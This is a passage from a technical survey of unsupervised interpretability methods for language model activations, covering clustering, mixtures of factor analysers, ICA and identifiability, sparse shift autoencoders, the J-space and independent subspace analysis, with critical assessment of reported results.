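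Single columns are arbitrary. One can happen to line up with something recognisable, as in these examples, but another training run could return a different mixture of the same directions. The researchers therefore present the examples as qualitative evidence.

GPT-5-mini also labeled each end of a column as semantic (about meaning) or syntactic (about form). Broad regions had more semantic variation and narrow regions had more syntactic variation. These labels are less reliable than the sorting of regions into broad and narrow. Three people and the model agreed perfectly when sorting 29 regions. On 58 column labels, agreement between people was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with the model was 0.44.

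A concept often covers several neighbouring regions, so a researcher who wants the whole concept has to decide which regions to join. One group in Llama had separate regions for emotions such as happiness and surprise, which together covered emotions in general. To measure how common this was, Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions and asked GPT-5-mini how many of the three regions with the nearest centres shared each region's theme. At least one did for 61% of regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%. They do not compare these results with randomly chosen regions, so it is unclear how much of the 61% comes from closeness.

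### Comparing the regions with sparse autoencoders

Shafran and colleagues took 50 activations per method and computed the interpretable fraction of each decomposition, which is the total length of the interpretable parts divided by the total length of all parts. This fraction averaged 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for sparse autoencoders.

The evaluation used a different test for each method. A sparse autoencoder's feature counted as interpretable if an existing description of it fitted the text, so a bad description counted against the feature. The offset in the mixture had no description, so graduate students looked at the ten activations with the closest coordinates in the same region and the ten with the most distant ones. The offset counted as interpretable if the activation and its neighbours shared a concept that was absent or much weaker in the distant group.

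The number of parts also differs. If a centre has length 10 and an offset has length 2, an interpretable centre gives a score of 0.83 even if the offset means nothing. A sparse autoencoder with 50 active features of equal length would need about 42 interpretable ones to match that. The comparison supports the claim that the mixture gives a person fewer things to read, but the gap between 0.96 and 0.29 doesn't measure how much more meaningful its parts are.

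The mixture's reconstructions were competitive with those of sparse autoencoders. The paper describes sparse autoencoders as more accurate in every setting, but it reports lower error for the largest mixture at two of the four layers. Plain k-means centres had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of a mixture with the same number of regions, so the local subspaces capture real variation. However, the mixture handles activations unlike its training data poorly, because it assigns them to a region even if none fits.

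To steer the model, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation x part of the way to a centre μ_k, replacing it with (1 − α)x + αμ_k. Adding the centre as if it were a direction worked about half as well, which we would expect if the centre represents a location. They tried 15 values of α for each of 250 random centres or features and kept each one's best result. GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations of "I think that" for fluency and for how well they fitted the concept.

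The mixture's centres beat sparse autoencoder features in most settings. Their median score was roughly twice as high on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, apart from layer 8. Adding regions did not consistently improve results. Fluency was slightly lower with the mixture, so the gain came from closer matches to the concept. Those matches again depended on descriptions from different sources for the two methods. Prompting and a supervised steering method beat the mixture.

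On a separate test of causal localisation, the mixture also outscored sparse autoencoders in all eight comparisons.

### An independent comparison

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested the mixture in *MAxBench* on six concepts that have many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They drew random points from each method's representation of a concept, moved the model's activation towards each point, and had a language model score the output from 0 to 2. The score combines fluency, adherence to the original instruction, presence of the concept and variety of its values. A representation of animals should therefore produce many different animals and nothing else.

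On the small model Gemma-3-1B, the mixture scored 1.40 and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.99. Subspaces fitted to texts about the concept and centred on the mean of those texts scored 1.54 to 1.59. But random points scattered in every direction around that mean, without any subspace, scored 1.39, almost the same as the mixture.

Much of the mixture's advantage over sparse autoencoders may therefore come from having a centre. Appapogu and colleagues sampled the sparse autoencoder features around zero, and the other methods also did worse when sampled that way. On the three larger models, random scatter around the mean did much worse, so the directions matter there too.

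The results for days of the week varied widely:

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| PCA on texts about days | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Prompting | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The 0.32 on Llama is a serious failure, possibly because the test used only the region most closely associated with the concept. If Llama's days are spread over several regions, one region can't represent them all. The test also used labelled examples to choose the region, so a lot of work remains after a mixture has found its regions. PCA did much better on days, but its task was easier because someone had already collected texts about the concept.

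Training on general text had one advantage, in that the mixture mentioned countries absent from the concept data more often. It averaged 65 such mentions, compared with 26 to 36 for the subspaces fitted to that data.

### Clustering differences between activations

Clustering activations groups whole inputs, but a concept may be easier to find as a difference that recurs between inputs. In *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) pair activations at random, subtract one from the other, run k-means on the differences, and use the cluster centres as concept directions. This resembles PCA on contrast pairs, but doesn't require choosing pairs that differ in a known concept.

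Some differences point in directions along which most activations are close to zero and a few are very large. These differences can dominate k-means and produce redundant clusters. Cornet and colleagues therefore divide each difference's squared distance to its centre by the skewness of the activations along that difference, which measures how lopsided their distribution is. A difference with skewness 5 gets a fifth of the weight of one with skewness 1. They reverse any difference with negative skewness, since the sign of a direction is arbitrary.

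The method assumes that activations spread equally in all directions around the concepts. If two groups have means μ_A and μ_B and covariances Σ_A and Σ_B, the direction that separates them best is proportional to (Σ_A + Σ_B)⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B). This direction matches the difference in means only when the combined spread is the same in every direction. Suppose the means differ by 2 along each of two axes, but the combined variance is 16 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The best direction is (0.125, 2), almost entirely along the second axis, while the difference in means weights both axes equally. Cornet and colleagues derived a version that allows for unequal spread, but it didn't improve their results.

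They tested the method on image, text and audio models, with 6,144 directions in each. For every labelled property in a dataset, they trained a one-number classifier on each direction and kept the lowest loss. Of the unsupervised methods they trained, theirs had the lowest loss on 13 of 20 tasks, including six of the eight image tasks and six of the eleven text tasks. The margins were sometimes negligible. For film-review sentiment in the text model DeBERTa, its loss was 0.685, compared with 0.693 for guessing. No unsupervised method did noticeably better, and a supervised one reached 0.639.

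This evaluation uses labels to pick the best of thousands of directions, so it tests whether the set contains a good direction, not whether anyone could recognise it without labels. The directions were at least fairly stable. On the image model DINOv2, matching directions from different random starts had an average correlation of 0.79 on ImageNet, compared with 0.59 for a widely used type of sparse autoencoder.

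### Differences caused by an instruction

LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, also study differences between activations but do not cluster them. They put the same instruction, such as one asking whether an object can be found in the desert, before every input. They then subtract the activation without the instruction from the activation with it, reading both at the last token of the final layer.

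On a set of 80 objects, this difference predicted the model's own yes-or-no answer better than the original activation did. For the desert question on Gemma-2-9B, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.86 to 0.96. This improvement is partly expected, because the instruction asks the model the same question whose answer the classifier has to predict.

The method is unsupervised in that nobody labels the objects, but a person chooses the concept and writes the question. The most effective steering direction also needed labels of a kind. LeVi and colleagues sorted inputs by whether the model answered "yes" or "no" and took the difference in means between the two groups. Steering with this difference changed the answer for 11 or 12 of 12 neutral objects, while steering with the average shift caused by the instruction changed at most two. For a question about malicious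 prompts, even the difference in means changed no answers. The method can therefore be convenient for studying a concept that fits into a question, but it can't reveal concepts that nobody thought to ask about.

### Clustering by sensitivity

Gordon and colleagues cluster *susceptibilities*, which measure how parts of a network respond to small changes in the training data. They make many small random changes to the network's parameters, staying close to their trained values. For each attention head, they then measure how a quantity tied to that head varies together with the network's loss on a particular next token. Formally, the susceptibility of head C to token y in context x is

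χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)],

where w is the changed parameters, φ_C is the quantity for the head, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token and L is the average loss. A positive value means that φ_C tends to be higher when the network predicts this token unusually well relative to others. With one such number per head, each token in context becomes a vector that researchers can cluster like an activation.

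One argument is that tokens should have similar vectors if they follow their contexts for similar reasons. For example, "Thus" and "Finally" can both follow a full stop because they start sentences. In the derivation, each vector is a weighted sum of the network's responses to patterns in the data. The weights depend on an unknown distribution of text, so the link between a particular cluster and a particular pattern remains a hypothesis.

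The conductance method found 510 clusters in the susceptibilities of 780,000 tokens in context, computed using Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. The clusters included variable names in mathematics, logical connectives and parts of code. Half matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on the larger Pythia-70M. This agreement between two very different methods makes it less likely that the matching clusters are artefacts of either one. The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, though this doesn't show which new clusters a larger model would have.

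### How clustering fails

Clusters often follow the current token. Many of Gemma's narrow regions do, and seven of 12 example groups from Pythia-14M each contain a single token. Some of these clusters are still informative. In Pythia-14M, the asterisk has separate clusters for multiplication and text formatting, and the full stop has separate clusters for decimal points and ends of sentences. To reduce the effect of token identity, researchers can cluster the activations of one token at a time, or subtract each token's mean activation first. Subtracting the mean also removes any meaning the token has in every context.

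Clustering can also cut a continuum at arbitrary points. Suppose activations are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 12. With three clusters, k-means cuts the line at 4 and 8. With four, it cuts at 3, 6 and 9, so none of the boundaries stay in place. The average squared distance to the nearest cluster centre is 12 with one cluster, 3 with two, 1.33 with three and 0.75 with four. A plot of these distances against k appears to have an elbow at two or three, although the data contain no clusters. Comparing the boundaries found with different values of k is a better check than the elbow. A mixture of factor analysers has the same problem with boundaries, but it can still be useful because several flat regions together can approximate a curved shape.

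Clustering has a more basic problem when features combine freely. If texts can be polite or rude, about cooking or law, and in English or French, the eight combinations form eight natural clusters, and none of them corresponds to politeness alone. Fifteen independent yes-or-no features have 32,768 combinations, more than the number of regions in the largest mixture that Shafran and colleagues trained. Forty such features have about 1.1 trillion, so almost every activation in a sample of 100 million would be the only member of its cluster. With fewer clusters, k-means groups activations by whichever features change them most and averages over the rest.

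A mixture can represent some of these features as variation within a region. But if politeness varies within both a cooking region and a law region, the mixture learns a separate subspace for each region. The axes inside each subspace are arbitrary, so the output doesn't show that the politeness directions in the two regions correspond.

Clustering differences avoids this in principle, because the difference between polite and rude can be the same for every topic, but it requires pairs that differ in little else. Random pairs can isolate single features when features are rare, but hardly ever when they are common. With 20 independent features that are each present half the time, only about one random pair in 52,000 differs in exactly one feature. If each feature is present just 1% of the time, 27% of pairs do, and most of the others don't differ at all.

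## Disentanglement and the assumptions that fix the axes

Clustering can need a separate group for every combination of features. *Disentanglement* instead separates a representation into parts that each carry one factor of variation, such as politeness or topic. This usually means that changing one factor should change only one part of the representation, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) note in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that disentanglement has no generally accepted formal definition.

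Many sets of axes can describe the same activations equally well. *Identifiability* is the guarantee that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one set of axes, up to trivial changes such as the order and scale of the factors. Without it, a method can return axes that each mix several factors and still fit the data perfectly.

### Why Gaussian factors have no preferred axes

Suppose that politeness, a, and formality, b, are independent Gaussian factors with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

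(1/2π) e^(−(a² + b²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of activations is round, so it looks the same after any rotation.

For example, a 45° rotation gives the new coordinates u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u and v are also two independent Gaussian factors with variance 1. Both descriptions predict the same distribution of data, so more data can't help to choose between them.

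PCA can find the factors if they have different variances and lie along orthogonal directions. But a network could store politeness and formality along directions only 60° apart, and PCA's directions are always orthogonal. In general, an activation is x = As, where s lists the factors, scaled to variance 1, and the columns of A are their directions. Whitening x turns A into a rotation and makes the data a round cloud again, with equal variance in every direction, so variance can't determine which rotation is correct. The columns of W_k in a mixture of factor analysers are arbitrary for the same reason.

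### Independent component analysis

The tie breaks if the factors aren't Gaussian. One measure of non-Gaussianity is *excess kurtosis*, the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by its squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

If a and b are independent with variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ, the excess kurtosis along a direction at angle θ to the first axis is κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). For two Laplace factors, this is 3 at 0°, about 1.9 at 30° and 1.5 at 45°. Mixing more factors makes the distribution more Gaussian, and an equally weighted sum of ten independent Laplace factors has an excess kurtosis of only 0.3. The rotated coordinates u and v are uncorrelated but not independent, because a very large value usually comes from just one factor, which makes u and v large at the same time.

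*Independent component analysis* (ICA) whitens the data and then rotates them until the coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible. In 1994, Comon proved that linearly mixed factors can be recovered, up to their order, sign and scale, if they are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. Standard ICA returns at most d directions in a d-dimensional space, so it can't separate all the features in superposition.

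Language models plausibly meet the non-Gaussian condition. A feature present at constant strength in 1% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of about 95, and Cornet and colleagues reported directions along which most activations are near zero and a few are very large. But a heavy-tailed direction isn't necessarily meaningful. The massive activation in the earlier example, with a value of 1,000 in one token out of 1,000, has an excess kurtosis of about 995, so ICA would find it before almost anything else.

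Independence is harder to defend, because formality varies with topic (legal texts are more formal than recipes) and may also vary with politeness. Comon's result doesn't cover dependent factors, however far from Gaussian they are.

### When the map can be nonlinear

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is not enough to identify the factors if the map from factors to data can be nonlinear. For example, two independent factors might be spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can replace each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate by 45°, and convert the results back to percentiles. The new coordinates are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is while (0.9, 0.5) moves to (0.82, 0.82), so changing only the first factor changes both new coordinates.

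The same construction works for Laplace factors. The mixed coordinates have the same excess kurtosis as the original ones, so measuring kurtosis can no longer detect the mixing.

Locatello and colleagues proved that for any two or more independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the distribution exactly while making every new factor depend on every old one almost everywhere. The data alone therefore don't determine which set of factors produced them. Disentanglement may still work in practice, but it requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

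Methods that look for directions in activation space already make one such assumption, that the map from factors to activations is linear. This assumption rules out the percentile construction, but it also means that these methods can fail on features that the model does not represent linearly.

### What happened in 12,000 training runs

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods find the right factors despite the theorem. All of them build on the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), in which an encoder turns each image into a distribution over a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the image from a sample. The best-known variant, the *β-VAE*, minimises

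reconstruction error + β × (divergence of the encoder's distribution from a standard Gaussian).

Setting β above 1 in a β-VAE limits how much information the latent variables can carry, in the hope that the network will use a separate variable for each factor. But the standard Gaussian looks the same in every direction, so matching the latent distribution to it doesn't favor any set of axes. Any such preference has to come from something else, such as the design of the network.

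The experiment tested six methods on seven sets of simple images with known factors, using six strengths of each method's extra penalty and 50 random starts for each strength. Each trained model was scored on six measures of disentanglement. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the scores. The method and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. In many cases, a model with a bad penalty strength scored higher than one with a good penalty strength because it had a better random start.

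The good runs were also hard to identify without labels, because quantities such as the reconstruction error didn't reliably predict disentanglement. Choosing settings on a labelled dataset and reusing them on another didn't help much either. The reused settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials, or 54.9% if the measure of disentanglement also changed.

The penalties also didn't quite have the intended effect. Most made the sampled numbers less correlated, but researchers usually use the encoder's mean output as the representation, and its coordinates generally became more correlated as the penalty grew. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the measures of disentanglement differ systematically and don't always agree.

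These networks learned from toy images, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. But the problem of choosing a run without labels is more general. If several sets of axes fit the data equally well, a low loss can't show that a run has found the right set.

### Sparsity

Sparsity can also determine the axes. Suppose two factors are each nonzero in 10% of activations, independently of each other. On the true axes, an activation has 0.2 nonzero coordinates on average. After a 45° rotation, both coordinates are almost always nonzero when at least one factor is, which happens in 19% of activations, so the average rises to 0.38. Choosing the axes with the fewest nonzero coordinates therefore recovers the factors.

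Unlike standard ICA, this approach can find more factors than dimensions. In the toy network that stored five features in a plane, if features are rare, most activations would lie along five lines from the origin, which reveal the feature directions. Sparse autoencoders depend on this idea and learn their dictionary by balancing reconstruction accuracy against sparsity.

Mathematicians have proved that sparse factors can be recovered under certain conditions, including that no two directions are too similar. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) doubt that language models meet this condition, because concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are correlated. The correlation is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the directions are too similar, because concepts can occur together and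 still have very different directions. They also cite a proof that the simple encoder in a standard sparse autoencoder can't always compute the best sparse code, even when the right directions can be recovered.

Most features in Paulo and Belrose's large sparse autoencoders didn't recur in a second training run on the same data, so either the conditions for a unique solution don't hold or training doesn't find it.

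Sparsity can favour the wrong directions. If two concepts always occur together, representing them with a single combined direction takes one active unit, while separate directions take two.

### Concept Component Analysis

A sparse autoencoder doesn't specify what the strength of a feature should measure. In *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), Liu, Gao and colleagues try to derive this from the way language models train. They assume that hidden discrete concepts, such as tense and topic, generate the text, and that the next token depends on the context only through these concepts. The model gives token y a probability proportional to e^(f(x)ᵀg(y)), where f(x) is the final activation for context x and g(y) is the model's output vector for y. Their theorem states that

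f(x) ≈ A q(x) + b,

where q(x) lists the log-probability of each value of each concept given the context. If the context makes the past tense 99% likely, for example, the entry for "past" is log 0.99 ≈ −0.01 and the entry for "not past" is log 0.01 ≈ −4.6. Each entry multiplies its own column of A.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The output vectors of different tokens must differ in enough directions to span the whole activation space.
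- The context must almost completely determine the concepts.
- The distribution of concepts given a token must vary little between tokens, and this variation must shrink fast enough as the context's uncertainty about the concepts goes to zero.

Liu and colleagues found good support for the first condition in three Pythia models, where a selected set of output vectors spanned nearly the whole space. To test the second, they trained classifiers on 27 concepts, such as singular versus plural and English versus French. The classifiers' average uncertainty was typically 0.1 to 0.3 bits (1 bit is complete uncertainty) in the smallest model and mostly below 0.15 bits in the two larger ones.

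But the second condition is about all the concepts together, and 1,000 independent concepts with 0.1 bits of uncertainty each would have a total of 100 bits, far from zero. The test also used words that clearly express each concept, while the start of an ordinary text often leaves its topic open. For the third condition, the paper gives an intuitive argument but no measurement.

The proof also seems to have a gap. It drops an error term by citing a lemma that certain differences between tokens go to zero, but as written, the lemma is about the weighted sum of log-probabilities that the theorem keeps. If this sum goes to zero, the theorem could be true without the activation depending on the concepts in any useful way. The result is better treated as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

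Even if the theorem holds, it doesn't determine the axes, because A is unknown. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they prove identifiability only up to a linear mixture and that unique recovery remains an open problem. They add a sparsity penalty to choose among the possible solutions. Because a log-probability of 0 means that a concept is certainly present, they apply the penalty to an approximate exponential of each feature, which is small when the concept is improbable. The encoder is linear apart from a normalisation step.

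To evaluate the method, they trained a classifier for each of the 27 concepts, matched each classifier to a different learned feature, and measured each pair's correlation. The best version of Concept Component Analysis had an average correlation of about 0.70 to 0.80 across five models, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for three types of sparse autoencoder. One of the sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately.

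The theory may not explain this advantage. On Pythia-70M, the exact exponential that the theory calls for reached a correlation of 0.70, even with activations limited to a numerically stable range, while the approximation reached 0.73. The published procedure also exponentiates both methods' features before computing the correlations, which could distort the sparse autoencoder's results. When Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on a few examples from each of 113 datasets, the differences between the methods were not statistically significant, though Concept Component Analysis did better on nearly all of the eight tests with shifted data.

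### Factors that change while others stay fixed

Data from more than one source can fix the axes even for Gaussian factors. In the example with politeness and formality, suppose a second collection of texts has variance 4 in politeness and still 1 in formality. The mixed coordinates u and v, which were uncorrelated in the first collection, now have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Only the original axes are uncorrelated in both collections.

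This requires no labels for individual texts, but the factors must keep the same directions in both collections, and their variances must change by different ratios. If both variances had quadrupled, the cloud would still be round. Contrastive PCA uses the same kind of information.

Pairs of texts can provide more information. If a text's activation is x = Ac, where c lists the concepts in the text, the difference between two activations is A times the change in the concepts, so the concepts that stay the same cancel out. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two descriptions of spectacle-like frames that differ in attractiveness, colour and texture but share a shape and an object. Such a pair can be used without labels for which three concepts changed.

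Their *sparse shift autoencoder* learns to reconstruct such differences with a linear encoder and decoder, plus constant offsets, while limiting the average number of concepts that appear to change. It can describe a difference as several changes at once, whereas Cornet and colleagues assigned each difference to one cluster.

The identifiability proof assumes that the network represents concepts linearly and that the directions of all the concepts that ever change are linearly independent, so there can be no more of these concepts than dimensions. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must together include changes in all the others, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously. If formality changed whenever language did, the two couldn't be told apart from the data. Most concepts can change in any given pair, as long as each one sometimes stays fixed while the others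 change.

Under these assumptions, accurate reconstruction alone recovers the concept changes up to an invertible linear mixture. The sparsity limit then removes the mixture. For example, if one concept changes by 2 and another stays fixed, the true coordinates are (2, 0), but a 45° rotation gives (1.41, 1.41), so both concepts appear to change. If the pairs are sufficiently varied, every mixture increases the average number of apparent changes, so the only remaining ambiguity is the order and scale of the coordinates.

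The guarantee holds only if the limit equals the true average number of changes, which researchers don't normally know. It also relies on an exact count of the changes, while the practical method penalises their total size because that is easier to optimise.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the average correlation between learned dimensions and their matched concept labels, where 1 is perfect. The first two rows use single words, and the others use existing datasets.

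| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best sparse autoencoder | Classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in language only | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The theory predicts the large gain on correlated concepts, because a pair can change one concept while holding the other fixed. The gains on the existing datasets are much smaller, and on the biographies the score varied by about 0.21 between runs. A direction for translating English into French, learned from words about occupations, also worked on words about household objects. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines on this test.

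These datasets came with ready-made contrastive pairs. Joshi and colleagues suggest that pairing texts at random would work in practice, but this would make the assumptions harder to meet because almost any concept can differ between two random texts from a broad collection. If a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, as superposition implies, their directions can't all be linearly independent, and the guarantee no longer applies. To avoid this, someone has to choose the pairs carefully so that only a few concepts vary.

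The proof also assumes that the number of varying concepts is known. In most of their experiments, the researchers learned as many dimensions as the activation had. In a separate test, using more dimensions than concepts made steering more accurate but substantially worsened the match with the labels, so accurate steering doesn't imply that a method has recovered the right concepts.

### Directions with distinguishable effects

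Some methods ignore the distribution of activations and choose directions by their effect on the output. Image generators show most clearly why this can help. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) includes a generator that turns a random vector z into an image. Usually z comes from a standard Gaussian, which has no preferred axes, so any meaningful directions must come from the way the generator uses z.

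Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, train a matrix of K candidate directions together with a classifier. For each training example, they generate one image from z and another from z + εa, where a is one of the directions and ε is a random step between −6 and 6. The classifier sees both images and has to guess which direction they used and how large the step was. The loss is

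L = (error in the direction) + 0.25 × |error in the step|.

Training adjusts the classifier and the directions, but not the generator. It favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart, such as zooming and changing colour. The classifier has to guess the step size because a direction could otherwise become easy to recognise by turning every image into the same one. For the same reason, training tended to make the directions very long, so the researchers had to fix the length of each one.

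The results included a direction that removes an image's background. This would have been hard to find with earlier methods because someone would have had to think of it first. The directions can be orthogonal but don't have to be, and *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) uses the method because of this flexibility.

Effects that are easy to distinguish can still combine several factors. Suppose one direction zooms in and brightens the image, while another zooms in and darkens it. A classifier could learn to tell these apart as easily as pure zooming and pure brightening, so the loss doesn't reliably favor the pure directions. Voynov and Babenko acknowledge that high classifier accuracy doesn't directly imply interpretability, so they also had eleven people judge whether each direction worked consistently and changed a single,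 easily interpreted factor.

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) applies a related idea to text models. Mack and Turner add a vector of fixed length to the residual stream at an early layer and train it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. This requires only one prompt and no labels or target output. Random vectors of the same length usually change little beyond the wording of the model's answer, so the trained vectors seem to lie along directions to which the later layers are unusually sensitive.

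A large effect still doesn't identify a unique direction. A follow-up, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, started from one vector that made a model write code and found hundreds more, all at right angles to each other, with very similar effects. The assumption that different directions have distinguishable effects is therefore false, at least for this behaviour. A researcher who knows only that a vector makes the model write code can't tell whether the model uses that direction to represent code.

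### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid this ambiguity by tying each direction to a specific output token. They compute the *Jacobian*, the matrix that describes how a small change in the activation at layer ℓ changes the final-layer activation at the same token and at later ones. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J_ℓ per layer, then multiply by the model's output matrix W_U. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token, and moving the activation along it tends to make the model more likely to produce that token, now or later.

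The method needs no labeled prompts, and each direction comes with a word, so much of the naming is automatic. Rotating the residual stream would rotate these directions too, but their words would stay the same. The directions are unique because the method defines each one by its average effect, but this doesn't prove that the model represents the word's meaning as a separate factor.

The *J-space* is a union of cones, not a subspace. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of all the token directions could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues allow only sums of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The sums for each choice of directions form one cone. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

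The small part of a vector that lies inside the J-space has a large effect on what the model says. The researchers extracted a vector for each item in a category, such as sports, and split it into a part inside the J-space, with a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Then, in separate prompts, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in the category and name it. Swapping one item's J-space part for another's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%.

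The method should have some advantage because it selects directions for their effect on output words. But it gives no separate direction to a concept whose name takes several tokens, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. The vocabulary, not the unlabelled prompts, determines which concepts it can find, and that vocabulary came from text people chose.

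## Splitting the whole space into independent subspaces

Another approach divides the whole activation space into orthogonal subspaces. Together, these account for every activation completely, whereas the J-space leaves out at least 90% of the variance in activations and a contrast method finds only the concept that separates its two sets of texts. Ideally, each subspace works like a variable in a computer program. For example, the variable "previous token" can have thousands of values but has only one at a time, and the program always stores it in the same place.

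Dividing the space into a dozen subspaces could make it much easier to interpret. If each subspace has a consistent meaning, a person needs to write only a dozen descriptions instead of examining every direction in a dictionary of 30,000.

### Independent subspace analysis

Independent component analysis looks for coordinates that are independent of each other. This is too strict for a property like the day of the week, which can be represented as a position on a circle, because the two coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other. *Independent subspace analysis* requires independence only between groups of coordinates. *Noninvasive Fetal Electrocardiography* (2021) gives an example in which electrodes record a mixture of a pregnant woman's heartbeat and her fetus's. Each heart produces several signals that depend on each other, but the mother's signals are independent of the fetus's.

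Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, set out the mathematics. As in independent component analysis, the data are first whitened, which leaves only a rotation to find. Here it is the one that minimises

H(y¹) + H(y²) + … + H(yᴹ),

where yᵐ is the m-th block of coordinates after the rotation and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the data as a whole, so a lower sum means that the blocks share less information. The axes inside each block remain arbitrary, as in a mixture of factor analysers.

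*Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances* (Póczos and Lőrincz, 2005) estimated these entropies from the distances between neighbouring points. Choosing the block sizes was harder. According to *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'* (Szabó and Lőrincz, 2007), earlier procedures assumed the sizes were known. *Multiple Independent Subspace Clusterings* (2019) instead merges subspaces pair by pair. Neighbour distance minimisation (NDM) combines similar techniques and applies them to language models.

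### Why exclusive features should share a subspace

Huang and Hahn start from an argument about superposition. In the pentagon of features, suppose two features whose directions are 144° apart are both active at strength 1. Their sum points exactly in the direction of a third feature, which lies between them. This third feature is inactive but has a reading of 0.62, while the two active features each have a reading of only 0.19. This confusion can't happen if at most one feature is active at a time.

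Sparsity makes such collisions rare, but mutual exclusion prevents them. Many properties of text are mutually exclusive. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "a". A network can therefore save space by packing the possible values of one variable into a small subspace. Values of different variables often occur together, so putting different variables in orthogonal subspaces helps avoid collisions between them.

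Huang and Hahn tested this by training a small network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions and recover them. The features formed two groups of 20. Each group was active 75% of the time, and when it was, exactly one of its features, chosen at random, was active. The trained network represented the two groups in orthogonal five-dimensional subspaces, with superposition within each. The separation was weaker when each group was inactive 75% of the time, because features from different groups were rarely active together.

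### The nearest-neighbour loss

NDM needs only the activations. It learns an orthogonal d × d matrix R, which rotates each activation h into ĥ = Rh, and then cuts the d coordinates of ĥ into S blocks. Each block is one subspace. For every activation and every block, the method finds the other activation that is closest *within that block*. The neighbour can be a different activation in each block. Training changes R to minimise

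(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ distance(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾),

where ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is block s of activation n, ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾ is its nearest neighbour in that block, and N is the number of activations.

The four corners of a unit square show why this works. Their horizontal and vertical coordinates are two variables, each with the values 0 and 1. On these axes, every point has another point at distance 0 in each one-dimensional subspace, so the loss is 0. After a 45° rotation, the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) lie at 0, 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41 along one new axis, and at 0, −0.71, 0.71 and 0 along the other, so two points on each axis no longer have another point at distance 0.

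| Point | Distance to nearest neighbour, new axis 1 | Distance to nearest neighbour, new axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The loss is now 0.71. The wrong axes mix the two variables, so each coordinate has three possible values instead of two, and some points no longer have a close neighbour.

The same example shows how training can fail. The loss rises as the axes turn away from the correct position, reaches 0.89 at about 27°, and then falls to 0.71 at 45°. If training started at 35° and always reduced the loss, it would stop at 45°. Huang and Hahn also found that R often got stuck in their toy networks. They dealt with this by randomly mixing pairs of subspaces during training, but the mixing helped less in larger toy networks and showed no benefit in preliminary tests on language models.

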